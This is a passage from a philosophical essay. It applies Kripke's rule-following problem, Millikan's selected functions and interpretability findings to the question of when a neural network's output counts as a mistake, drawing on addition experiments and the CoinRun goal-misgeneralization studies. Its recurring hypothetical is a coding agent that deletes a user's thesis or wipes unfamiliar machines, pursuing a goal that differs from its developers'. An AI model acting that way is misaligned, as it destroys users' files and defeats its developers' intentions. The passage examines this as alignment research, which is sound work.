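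Dewhurst offers a comparison that fits goal misgeneralization better than a broken gear does. It comes from the philosopher Justin Garson, who suggests that many mental disorders are mismatches between a person and a new environment. A child may become aggressive to cope with an abusive home and later, somewhere safer, be diagnosed with conduct disorder, though nothing in the child need have broken. Similarly, a misgeneralized goal served well enough in training and does harm elsewhere, while the network works as it always did. The comparison explains why looking for damage would be useless, but not what makes the goal the network's own, because what served well in training was, again, whatever the developers' measure of success rewarded.

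It is also often unclear whose wishes should count under the designers' standard. A coding agent, for example, has a developer, a user, and perhaps a company that built a product around it. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, asks which user of a computer gets to stipulate what it is computing, and leaves the question open. Tucker allows that a device may miscompute by one party's norms but not by another's.

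The parties' wishes may also leave a case undecided. Buda and colleagues describe Tatsuo Horiuchi, a retiree who painted in Excel because he did not want to pay for graphics software. Excel was not designed for painting, but nobody had ruled that use out. Buda and colleagues count such a use as a miscomputation only if the specification explicitly forbids it. By that definition, an agent that deletes files has not miscomputed if no instruction covered the files, even if the deletion harms their owner.

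Finally, Kripke's sceptic can question the designers too. Suppose they say that they wanted an agent that deletes only temporary files. He will ask what made that their intention, rather than another that matches it in every case they had considered but differs in this one. They can answer that they know what they wanted, just as you know that you meant plus, but that is the claim he asked you to support. The designers' intention can determine what counts as a malfunction only if something already determines what they intended.

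### Whether a mistake needs an "ought"

*The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, a paper about tools and other artefacts, maintains that "Where there is room for error or mistake, there is normativity". If so, a network's mistake must be something it ought not to have done, and a standard of its own must bind it in some way. Whether this requirement is too strong depends on a dispute about meaning that Kripke started.

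Kripke's normativity objection rests on the claim that the connection between what you mean and what you go on to do is "normative, not descriptive". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, part of this is uncontroversial, namely that meaningful words have conditions of correct use. Philosophers disagree about whether those conditions by themselves imply anything about what people ought to do.

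Anandi Hattiangadi, and Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss in joint work, are among the philosophers who deny that a word's correctness conditions carry an "ought". Boghossian, who had drawn attention to the correctness conditions of "green" in 1989, took the same view in 2005. On their view, a correctness condition sorts uses of a word much as a fairground height limit sorts children into those who are tall enough for the ride and those who are not. A child who is too short has done nothing wrong. A witness who tells the court that a blue car was green has applied the word incorrectly. Perhaps she ought not to have done so, but the reason lies in the law against perjury, in morality or in her own wish to tell the truth. If she wants to mislead the court, the meaning of "green" gives her no reason to stop.

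Daniel Whiting defends the "ought". He holds that a word's meaning permits speakers to apply it correctly and obliges them not to apply it incorrectly, although other considerations can override both. This lets him say that the lying witness breaks a rule of meaning, and that someone who lies to save a life breaks it with good reason. But whenever an obligation seems to be missing, he can say that something else has overridden it, so it is hard to think of a case that would decide between him and his critics.

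Kripke may have needed only a weaker kind of "ought". The hypothetical "ought" he described in his 2021 seminar applies only to people who intend to keep to what they meant, so critics who deny that meaning creates unconditional obligations are not disagreeing with him. Claudine Verheggen takes a similar position but adds that such hypothetical implications are essential to meaning. Rain, by contrast, gives you a reason to take an umbrella if you want to stay dry, but it would still be rain if it gave nobody a reason to do anything.

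Hannah Ginsborg locates the normativity in an attitude. As Reiland explains, she combines dispositions with a primitive normative attitude to explain how people who use words with understanding differ from automata. Roughly, people who mean addition are disposed to give sums, and they also take each answer to be appropriate, without needing to consult a rule first. An adding machine gives the same answers but has no attitude toward them.

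If a mistake requires an unconditional obligation, a small network trained to add almost certainly makes none, since it is hard to see how it could have obligations. Its answer of 28 would be wrong only by its developers' standard. Ginsborg's view gives the same result. A language model is harder to judge, because it can write that its answer was right, or apologise for it, and we would need to know whether those words express anything like the attitude she describes. Reiland thinks her account can apply only to conceptual thought at the level of a whole person, not to all mental representation.

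The hypothetical "ought" requires less, but it still requires an aim. If the coding agent's goal is to clear out temporary files, it should have left the user's thesis alone. This "ought" follows from the goal and the fact that the thesis was not a temporary file, so engineers have nothing further to look for. For them, it is equivalent to the critics' view that a network makes a mistake whenever its output fails to meet one of the network's own conditions.

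That weaker requirement seems enough to separate capability failures from misgeneralized goals. An agent that deletes the thesis because it misread a folder name has not achieved its goal, whereas an agent whose goal was to wipe the machine has. Neither description depends on whether the agent was under an obligation. But dropping the "ought" does not make it easier to say which condition is the network's own. Jerry Fodor and Ruth Millikan try to explain meaning in terms of natural facts, and Boghossian doubts that anyone can, but all three agree that whatever gives a state its meaning must also determine when it is correct.

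## The hoverfly: mistakes as failures to do what a trait was selected for

Male hoverflies hover in one spot and dart after passing females, but they also dart after pebbles, distant birds and midges. A male that chases a pebble seems to have made a mistake, although nobody designed him and he has never given himself a rule. Millikan (1990) uses this example to answer Kripke in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, arguing that the standard for a mistake comes from the history of the species. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts still exist. Pumping is therefore the heart's selected function, the effect for which natural selection preserved it.

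Millikan agrees with Kripke that dispositions can't determine what a person means. Including the disposition to accept correction doesn't help, she thinks, because people also miscorrect themselves, as she often does when adding long columns of figures. On her view, to mean addition by "plus" is to have the purpose of adding, and a mistake is a failure to achieve that purpose. If you had to put the purpose into words, the sceptic could reinterpret them, as he reinterpreted "count". So the most basic purposes must be unexpressed, and the hoverfly is her example of a creature that has one.

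### The rule that explains the flights

The male does not turn towards the female and follow her. He turns away and accelerates in a straight line that will cross her path. Females are all about the same size, so he first sees them at about the same distance, 0.7 metres. They cruise at about 8 metres per second, and he accelerates at 30 to 35 metres per second squared. Given these constants, the turn he needs depends only on what is happening on his retina:

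turn = a − v/10 ± 180°

Here a is the angle of her image from the centre of his retina, and v is the image's speed across the retina in degrees per second. If a is 60° and v is 100° per second, he must turn 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, or 130° in the opposite direction. The biologists Collett and Land found that males follow this rule even when the target is a dried pea or a flying block of wood.

Millikan then invents a counterpart to quus. Suppose that no female has ever crossed a male's retina clockwise at between 500° and 510° per second. The "quoverfly" rule then fits every successful flight in the history of the species:

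turn = a − v/10 ± 180°, unless the image is moving clockwise at between 500° and 510° per second

stay put, otherwise

Millikan rejects this rule because the exception does not help explain how any male caught a female. She compares the exception to the color of a red, fur-lined coat. The fur lining explains why the coat keeps her warm, and the color adds nothing to the explanation. The hoverfly's rule includes only what is needed to explain why his ancestors reproduced. That rule also covers new cases, so a male who sees a combination of angle and speed that no hoverfly has ever met still has a correct turn to make.

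The sceptic could object that "exception" is our word, and that someone who started from the quoverfly rule would see the ordinary rule as the complicated one. Millikan admits that she assumes, without defending it, a real difference between natural and artificial properties. David Lewis appealed to the same difference, but Millikan needs it for less. Naturalness would have had to override Smith's actual answers to make her 28 an error, whereas Millikan uses it only to identify which parts of an explanation are superfluous.

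### Errors that every hoverfly makes

If females do sometimes pass at those speeds, but every normal male has a blind spot there and stays put, the quoverfly rule fits the dispositions of the whole species. Millikan still counts staying put as a failure, because no male became an ancestor by doing it. Dispositional theories could not account for errors that everyone makes regularly in normal conditions. The hoverfly is under no obligation, but he has a condition he can fail to meet, which is all that a mistake seemed to require.

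A trait can have a function that it seldom performs. Sperm have tails because some earlier sperm reached an ovum, and reaching one is still a sperm's function even though nearly all of them fail. A crippled male hoverfly has no disposition to make the correct turn, but making it remains one of his purposes. If a gust of wind blows a male round to the correct angle, he has matched the rule by accident and shown no competence.

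Making the right turn is a means to catching a female, and Millikan treats both as functions. When a male hoverfly darts after a distant bird, he makes the right turn for the image on his retina, so he succeeds at the first function but fails at the second. He reliably chases everything that looks about the size of a female, but chasing everything of that size is not one of his functions, because only the chases that ended with a female led to descendants.

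### Training as a history of selection

Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, repeatedly moves every weight in a network slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that falls as the network's score on the training objective improves. A trained network therefore has its weights because of what they did to the loss, much as hoverflies have their reflex because of what it did for their ancestors. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, call training a form of artificial selection and take the function of a set of weights to be its role in reducing the loss. An output would then be a mistake if it failed to do what training reinforced earlier outputs for doing.

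This would change the verdict on a network that was trained on correct sums but still drops the carry. Its answer of 28 for 19 + 19 seemed wrong only according to the developers' answer key, but that key also helped produce the weights. Training produced those weights because they brought the network's answers closer to the correct sums. Giving 28 instead of 38 never did that, so it resembles the hoverfly's blind spot. Similarly, a network that learned from numbers below 57 and then answers 5 to 68 + 57 has made a mistake, because the limit of 57 does not help explain why its weights lowered the loss.

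Whether this process is selection is debatable. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the objection that mutations are random, whereas gradient descent moves the weights in a useful direction. They reply that both processes establish a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. I think a more serious difference is that natural selection works on a population.

 

Gradient descent usually modifies a single network, and nothing reproduces or dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* allows functions to come from natural selection or "some other similar process", which leaves open how similar it must be. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think it is unclear whether networks undergo the relevant kind of selection, but they cite the philosopher Nicholas Shea's view that learning can confer functions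 without that kind of selection.

Millikan also allows for learning, but her version does not transfer easily to networks. A rat that falls ill after eating soap will avoid the taste of soap, and avoiding it becomes one of the rat's purposes even if no rat has ever eaten soap before. The rat gets this purpose from an inherited learning mechanism, which natural selection preserved because it kept earlier rats away from poison. Engineers chose gradient descent, so if a network acquired its purposes as the rat does, we would trace them back to the engineers, and the designers would again set the standard for what counts as a mistake. The proposal therefore needs something like Shea's view, on which the learning itself is enough to give the network purposes.

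The kind of training may matter too. In supervised learning, the developers supply the right answers, and the algorithm calculates how to adjust the weights. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, partly at random, and the ones that lead to reward become more likely. That is closer to natural selection, since the actions vary and which ones last depends on their results. Butlin, in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses Fred Dretske's theory of agency to argue that reinforcement learning gives rise to goals while supervised learning does not. But even if the adding network has no goals, it still has its weights because of their effect on the loss, and Millikan's argument about the quoverfly rule needs only that kind of explanation.

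### Identical networks with different histories

If functions come from history, two identical things can differ in function. Philosophers discuss the example of Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a person who comes into existence by chance. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Shea accepts that Swampman's states would not represent anything definite at first. Likewise, a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained network's weights would give the same answers as the network, but none of them would be mistakes. So someone who had a network's weights but no record of its training could find out everything it would do and still be unable to tell which of its outputs were mistakes.

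*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes dropping etiological functions, which depend on a thing's history. Researchers who study the inside of a network usually want to know how its parts contribute to the job it does now. On this proposal, a system's function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do, and a part's function is its contribution to that, even if nobody knows the part exists. For example, certain minerals had the function of making Roman concrete durable in seawater, although the Romans had never heard of them. The proposal allows for error, but only by the standard of the people who design or use the system.

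### When later training changes the objective

Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually fine-tune it by training it further, often on people's ratings of its answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that fine-tuning for truthfulness gives a model the function of producing true statements, so a false statement is a failure by that standard, however often the model makes one. They draw a comparison with prey animals, which often flee when no predator is there because a false alarm does less harm than being eaten.

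Many people believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If a model trained only to predict text completes a sentence with this belief, it does what training reinforced, provided that such sentences usually end that way. After fine-tuning for truthfulness, the same output is a mistake, even if the weights responsible for it have hardly changed. Functions can also change in biology, where feathers probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them fly.

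It is harder to say when a function changes. It seems better to judge each disposition by why the network still has it than by the latest training objective, because otherwise a single step of fine-tuning would turn many outputs into mistakes at once. A disposition that fine-tuning reinforced has a new function, while one that fine-tuning never affected keeps its old function. A model trained in several stages may then have no single standard, and the same sentence could succeed as a prediction but fail as a statement of fact. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that even a few worked examples in a prompt can set a standard, in which case some functions would last no longer than a conversation.

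### Wrong labels

Suppose the developers make an error in the training data that gives every sum with a carry the wrong answer, so 19 + 19 appears as 28. The network learns to answer 28. The developers wanted 38, but training selected the network's weights because they produce answers like 28, so 28 is correct by the network's selected function. The standard that comes from training can therefore differ from what the developers intended.

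Similarly, Millikan's rat acquires the purpose of avoiding soap even if the soap was harmless and an infection made it ill. It could even learn to avoid corn when corn is the only food that would keep it from starving. We can still say that something has gone wrong, because the rat's learning mechanism has the function of protecting it from poison. The only comparable purpose behind the network's training belongs to its developers.

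Wrong labels are also a problem for the claim that fine-tuning gives models the function of telling the truth. If the raters believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, a model earns as much reward for saying so as for a true statement. The comparison with prey fails here, because predators themselves killed the animals that did not notice them, whereas a model's reward depends on the facts only through a rater's opinion. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, makes a related objection, that the selection history of language models "borrows its world-connection from human raters". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that fine-tuning directs a model's representations towards human beliefs, which fits the history better, because the model was rewarded for answers the raters thought true.

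### Doing what earned reward

Suppose that the coding agent trained on machines that held only temporary files, and that it earned reward for clearing them. The fact that the files were temporary is then like the red of Millikan's coat, because it adds nothing to the explanation of why the agent earned reward. Training reinforced deleting files. If the agent deletes a thesis on a user's machine, it is competently doing what earned reward before, so by its own standard it has made no mistake. An agent with the same history that misread a folder name and left the files in place would have made a mistake. In this case, selected function distinguishes a misgeneralized goal from a capability failure.

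The result changes if the training machines also held other files and the agent lost reward for deleting them. "Temporary" then helps to explain the rewards, so deleting the thesis is a mistake whatever caused it. But suppose training left this agent disposed to clear temporary files on familiar machines and to skilfully wipe unfamiliar ones. Judged by selected function, wiping a machine and misreading a folder name are both mistakes, so in this case selected function does not separate a different goal from a capability failure. Selected function depends on what training reinforced, but training can also produce dispositions it never reinforced, and the engineers need to know what the agent now steers towards.

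A training history may also fit several descriptions that differ by more than a needless exception. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) reports Jerry Fodor's complaint that if all and only flies are small, dark flying things, then catching flies and catching small, dark flying things seem to be the same biological function. Theorists who appeal to selection disagree about such cases. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Karen Neander's view that a toad's perceptual states represent small, dark, moving objects, which would mean that a toad snapping at a pellet has perceived it correctly. Millikan's reasoning about the hoverfly implies that the toad has made a mistake, because only flies fed its ancestors.

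Networks raise the same problem. One agent was trained on the video game CoinRun to reach a coin that always lay at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" both fit every reward it earned. Its developers could have separated the two goals by moving the coin around during training. Moving it after training gives them evidence about the agent's dispositions, but it doesn't change the training history, which was supposed to set the standard for what counts as a mistake.

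## Addition in trained networks: slips from a rule or a different rule

The CoinRun agent's training history fits two goals equally well, so history alone doesn't determine which goal to judge the agent by. Another place to look for a standard is inside the trained network. If a network contains a procedure for adding and sometimes fails to carry it out, its wrong sums are mistakes in the strict sense. Addition is a good test case because nobody disputes the right answers and researchers can train as many adding networks as they like.

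Barman and colleagues, who apply Kripke's argument to language models, trained six small ones on addition. Each model's training used 50,000 sums of numbers up to a fixed length, which ranged from six to 30 digits. They trained each model both with numbers written as ordinary text and with a code calculated from each number's value, which either replaced the written number or appeared alongside it. They then tested the models on new sums of the same lengths and on slightly longer ones, counting an answer as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

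| Model | Longest numbers in training | Text: training lengths | Text: 1–2 digits longer | Text: 3–4 digits longer | Codes: training lengths | Codes: 1–2 digits longer | Codes: 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 digits | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.5 | 58.3 | 1.4 |
| OPT-125M | 6 digits | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 59.0 | 1.5 |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 99.3 | 59.3 | 1.5 |
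| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

Working from text, Llama-3.2-1B got 94.4% of sums right at the lengths it had trained on, but only 0.1% right with 16 or 17 digits. Small slips adding up would not produce this drop. If the model had a small, constant chance of getting each digit wrong, it would still get roughly 90% of the longer sums right.

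Two of the six remedies that Barman and colleagues tried use the number codes. In the three smallest models, the code replaced the written number and a separate component wrote out the answer. The larger models kept the text and received the code as well. The third remedy, Abacus, labels each digit with its column. Of the remedies, it worked best on long sums. With it, Qwen3-0.6B scored 91.8% on sums of the lengths used in training, 72.9% on sums one or two digits longer, and 34.2% on sums three or four digits longer.

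The researchers tried the other remedies on the simpler task of saying whether all the numbers in a list are positive. They told a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, to assume that the answer is yes, read from left to right and switch to no at the first negative number. This helped with short and moderate lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. When they trained a small network to write down the running answer after each number, the collapse came at longer lists. They also changed the formula the network uses to weigh earlier parts of its input. None of the six remedies removed the collapse.

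Barman and colleagues argue that a network that had learned the rule for addition would also add numbers longer than those in its training, or at worst become gradually less accurate as memory or precision ran short. They take a sudden collapse in accuracy to show that the network learned only patterns specific to the number lengths it was trained on.

### Limits that cause a sudden fall

Some limits make accuracy fall gradually, and others make it fall suddenly. Tiredness adds a small risk of error to every column, so a tired person gets steadily worse as sums get longer. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display adds any two numbers that fit and fails on the rest. It uses the same procedure for all of them, and would add nine-digit numbers with a wider display.

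Networks can have limits like the calculator's. To add in columns, a network has to match each digit of one number with the digit in the same place in the other. If no number in training had a seventh digit, training never adjusted how the network handles a seventh column. It may fail there even if it adds and carries perfectly once it has matched the digits. The Abacus result supports this explanation. The labels contain no information about carrying, yet they raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on slightly longer sums from 0% to 72.9%.

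If matching up the digits is part of adding, a network that can't do it has learned only some of the procedure, so asking whether it has "acquired the rule" is too crude. Barman and colleagues concede that longer numbers test both whether a network can represent them and whether it can apply the procedure to them.

The scoring also makes the fall look steeper. A network that always stops one digit too early gets 0%, however well it adds.

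*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) states that a failure does not show that a model lacks a capacity if an equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with the model having it. At least part of the collapse here has such an explanation.

A gradual decline does not show that a network is adding, either. The cipher clerks who never carry follow a different rule perfectly, and their answers match the true sums only when no column needs a carry. If all digits are equally likely, this happens in 55% of one-digit sums, about 30% of two-digit sums and about 5% of five-digit sums. Their scores on addition would therefore decline smoothly as the sums got longer, even if they never made a slip.

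### Writing a rule down and applying it

Barman and colleagues also tested whether models can state a rule and then use it, with 214 pairs of school word problems. In one problem, a woman gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the general formula, (a − b − c)d, and then apply its own formula to a problem with the same structure but different quantities, for example by computing (347 − 53 − 89) × 17 = 3,485.

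Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B solved the second problems about equally well when asked directly (91.6% and 90.2%), but the smaller Qwen3-8B solved only 72.0% by its own formula, compared with 86.9% for Qwen3-32B. An easier set of 190 addition and subtraction problems showed a similar gap between answers and formulas. Without worked examples, Qwen3-8B gave the right number for 90.0% and the right formula for 64.7%, although a formula counted as right only if it matched the expected one exactly.

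The researchers then raised the largest quantity in each second problem to 13 digits. Qwen3-32B had written a correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It solved 181 of those with the original quantities and 90 with the large ones. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct still wrote more than 85% of its formulas correctly, but its score for applying them fell from 59.3% to 2.3%.

These errors look like mistakes by the model's own standard, since it wrote the formula and then gave a number that the formula does not yield. But that assumes the formula influenced its answer, and another of their experiments gives reason to doubt that.

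In that experiment, the prompt told the model to add the last digits and the carry, write down the result's last digit, and repeat with the remaining digits, recording every step. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode switched off, got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. A constant 2% chance of error per digit would give about 49% at 35 digits, so the decline looks much like that of someone who knows the procedure and sometimes slips.

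Only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct set of recorded steps. Across all lengths, the model recorded the right carry 49.4% of the time, about what it would get by writing the same carry every time. For 55,900 + 40,560, it added a zero to the answer at every step, finished with steps that imply 100,000, and then gave the correct answer, 96,460. Of its 594 correct sums, 28 matched the result of its recorded steps. It must have reached most of the others by a method it did not write down, so we can't use the written procedure to decide which of its wrong answers were slips.

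### Sums too long to take in

Perhaps the answers a network gives to long sums matter less than those it would give if it had enough room. Kripke aimed his finitude objection at this kind of reply. He argued that a person's dispositions do not extend to numbers too long for that person to take in.

Blackburn (1984), in *The Individual Strikes Back*, suggests that there is an answer you would accept even for a sum too large for you to finish. It is the answer you would reach by repeating, often enough, procedures you are already disposed to use. He compares this to a brittle glass, which would break if it struck a rock on Alpha Centauri, even if it would decay before anyone could get it there. He thinks that doubting there is such an answer because you could never repeat the procedures that often is like suspecting that the glass is "shmittle", meaning that it breaks when struck except in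 certain unobserved cases. Such a doubt would apply to all dispositions.

Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, replies that the glass would be the same glass on Alpha Centauri, but you would have to become a different kind of creature to take in numbers that large. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supposes that you would need a brain the size of the universe, and what you could do with that brain is not among your present abilities. Boghossian accepts that we may consider how you would answer when sober and rested, because that changes your circumstances without changing your powers.

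GPT-2 is more like the glass. It has a table with an entry for each of 1,024 positions in a text, so it can't process a longer text unless someone gives it more weights. Llama and Qwen models are like the person, because they calculate positions by a formula. The same weights can process a longer text on a computer with more memory, and that seems to be a change of circumstances.

This does not support the claim that these networks mean addition. With longer numbers, the networks give mostly wrong answers. If Llama-3.2-1B's extended dispositions determine its rule, the rule agrees with addition for most sums of up to 15 digits and almost never after that. The finitude objection matters less for such a network because we can find out what it would do, but the error objection then applies fully. The sceptic can also still choose a function that differs from addition only for numbers too long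 for any computer.

Boghossian considers a better version of Blackburn's idea, by the philosophers C. B. Martin and John Heil. A Turing machine, a simple theoretical model of a computer, has a tape that stores symbols and a table of rules for handling them. The table determines which function the machine computes, however short the tape. If part of your brain held a rule for adding and other parts only limited which numbers reached it, you could be like an adding machine with a short tape. Boghossian finds this appealing for addition, though he doubts that anyone could divide up the concept of water in the same way. He objects that we would still have to say which rule that part of the brain follows, and that part will eventually break down too.

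### A procedure the network really contains

Following Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. In these terms, the adder with a short tape has competence in addition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws the usual lesson that neither passing nor failing one test settles whether the capacity is there.

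*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes several ways a competent model can fail. The test may demand more than the ability it is meant to measure. For example, models often do better when researchers compare the probabilities they give to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when a prompt asks which sentence is better English. A model may also need more computation than the test allows, and can succeed once it has room to write out intermediate steps. Or one mechanism in the network may interfere with another.

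On one definition, competence is a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This avoids treating networks as if they had human knowledge, but whoever sets the task chooses the standard. A network might be competent both at addition and at adding without carrying, as many people are, and we can't tell from the definition which it was doing when it answered 28.

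A stricter idea of competence ties it to a rule inside the system. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) discusses a theory of inference by Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum, on which a mind can have a rule built into its architecture even if, because of regular performance errors, it is disposed to follow the rule only a small percentage of the time. The rule describes what the mind would do without those errors. Smith could therefore have addition built in even though she never carries, and her 28 would be a mistake.

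This gives the verdict that dispositional theories could not, but only if we can define a performance error without mentioning the rule. Otherwise we could credit Smith with any rule and count her departures from it as errors. Gottlieb and colleagues do not apply the theory to language models in this way. They suspect that such models, if they think at all, only move from one thought to another by association. If so, a model has no built-in rule of inference to break.

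*What Do Large Language Models Know?* uses a less demanding notion, tacit knowledge, from the philosopher Martin Davies. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if a single internal cause produces all the behaviour that falls under the rule. Researchers can test for this by changing the suspected cause. Kevin Meng and colleagues altered a language model's stored association so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then also wrote that people walking to the tower pass the Brandenburg Gate.

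One could test addition similarly by finding a mechanism that computes carries and switching it off. If the network adds by a general procedure, it should then get every sum with a carry wrong. If it has memorised each sum separately, changing one stored answer should leave the others unchanged. Two networks that give identical answers could differ in this respect, so the test provides evidence that the answers alone do not.

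### Reading the procedure out of a network

In the classic case, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2022 how a small network adds numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 gives 2. The network represents each number as angles around several circles, much as a clock hand represents the hour. To add two angles x and y, it uses school formulas such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. It then answers with the number whose angles best fit the result.

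The network first memorised its training examples and later developed the general method. Millière and Rathkopf report that it contained both for a while, and that the memorised answers interfered with its performance on new sums until a later stage of training removed them. Other researchers found that fully trained networks can also contain several methods of addition at once, and that these may interfere with one another.

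A wrong answer from the intermediate stage is the best example so far of a slip from a rule that a network contains. The network has a general method that gives the right answer, but its memorised answers override it. The wrong answer also counts as a slip by the standard of selected function. Training preserved the memorised answers because they lowered the loss on the training sums. Their effect on other sums never lowered the loss, so it is not part of their function.

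Researchers have not found anything as clear in large language models. According to *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), nobody has yet found a mechanism that they can alter so that the output digits and the resulting carry both change correctly while the rest of the calculation stays intact. Most studies ignore carries. One detected information about the carry inside a model but did not show that the model uses it. The published mechanisms may therefore be only incidental parts of how these models add. Barman and colleagues cite Yaniv Nikankin and others, who found that language models do arithmetic with many separate rules of thumb rather than a general algorithm.

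*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a small network trained to multiply represents the carry explicitly if its output has a space before each digit. The network stores the carry at the space and predicts the next digit from there. The paper suggests that large models lack such a system because their training data never forced them to carry systematically.

If a model adds by many rules of thumb, it is harder to say what a slip would be. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare a language model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for their successors. Some notes are expert, some are careless, and no one presides. A model can likewise contain a sound procedure that others override. To decide when to trust a model, they propose asking whether it reliably uses a sound procedure and whether that procedure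 controls the output. This test is useful to a doctor who needs a diagnosis, but "sound" here means correct by the doctor's standard, and the unsound procedures are as much a part of the model as the sound ones. To say that the model slipped, we need a reason to count the sound procedure as its rule and the others as interference.

### The wire that fails after 57 pulses

A complete account of how a network adds would let researchers rule out many of the sceptic's suggestions. For instance, a network that followed quus by checking whether each number is below 57 would need a mechanism for the check, and researchers could see that this one has none. They could also predict its answers to untried sums. But they would still have to decide which parts of the account describe the network's rule and which describe its breakdowns.

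Boghossian shows why with an example from Stabler, whose reply to Kripke relied on how a machine runs when nothing disturbs it. A wire carries electrical pulses from one end to the other. If we let the number of pulses stand for a number, the output equals the input, so the wire computes the identity function. Real wires wear out, and this one stops working after 57 pulses. The sceptic says that it was always computing another function:

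bent(x) = x, if x is less than 58

bent(x) = 0, otherwise

Stabler answers that, according to simple physics, the wire would have gone on transmitting pulses if normal conditions had lasted. But this assumes that normal conditions are those in which the wire conducts. If they are instead those in which it conducts 57 pulses and then fails, the wire computes bent correctly and would be malfunctioning if it transmitted a 58th pulse. The two descriptions agree on every fact about the metal. Stabler thinks it is usually obvious which conditions people intend, and Boghossian points out that this amounts to agreeing with Kripke that the designer's intentions decide which conditions are normal.

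The sceptic can likewise say that an adding network's rule is to give the sum for numbers of up to 15 digits and, for longer ones, whatever the weights produce. If the network contains both a general method and memorised answers that interfere with it, he can say that it follows the rule that results from the two together. Both descriptions are consistent with the mechanism.

Boghossian doubts that selection can rule out such descriptions, because evolution would not favour one way of treating numbers that no creature could take in over another. Millikan could reply that an exception for such numbers explains no more about a trait's survival than the quoverfly's exception does. This reply works for the memorised answers, where a general method exists and we can ask what each mechanism was for. It is less clear that it works for 16-digit sums. If the network learned its rules of thumb column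 by column, the 15-digit limit is part of how it achieved low loss, and leaving the limit out would credit the network with a generality it never had.

An engineer can use the distinction between a procedure and what interferes with it without answering the sceptic. If switching off an interfering mechanism stops a coding agent from deleting the user's files, the agent could already do what its developers wanted, and the deletions were probably a capability failure. If the deletions continue, the agent may have a different goal or a poor procedure for the intended one. Looking for interference would not tell the engineer which, because in either case the agent's main procedure would be producing the deletions.

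## The CoinRun agent: how goal misgeneralization is defined and measured

If looking inside a network does not settle whether it has a different goal or a poor procedure for the intended one, an engineer can ask how skilful the unwanted behaviour is. Skill suggests a different goal, just as someone who opens a stranger's safe in four minutes probably meant to open it. Researchers built the concept of goal misgeneralization on this inference, and their standard example is a CoinRun agent that ran past the coin.

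### Moving the coin

A CoinRun character starts at the left end of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the right end. According to *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, the coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the character dies or gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. A program generates the levels, so researchers can test an agent on ones it has never seen.

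Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always at the far right. They then put the coin in random reachable places. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. They concluded that its ability to get through levels had carried over, but its objective had not. They first called this an objective robustness failure and later adopted Rohin Shah's suggested term, "goal misgeneralization".

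The agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident, so the number of coins it collected is poor evidence of what goal it was pursuing. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the training and tested the resulting agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that ignored the screen and chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got the coin in 55.50%. The trained agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points may just come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck.

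In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues checked this more directly by making the coin invisible. Their agent still earned almost the same reward, which would be very surprising if it had been looking for the coin.

Slightly varying the coin's position in training changes the result. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the levels. At 2%, the agent ran past the coin to the end of the level about a third as often as it did with no variety, and the rate fell further as the variety increased. Shah and colleagues trained an agent with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and it then went for coins throughout the level. In the *coinrun videos* that accompany their paper, the original agent dodges the monsters, reaches the end and stays there without reward until time runs out, while the agent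 with more varied training gets the coin.

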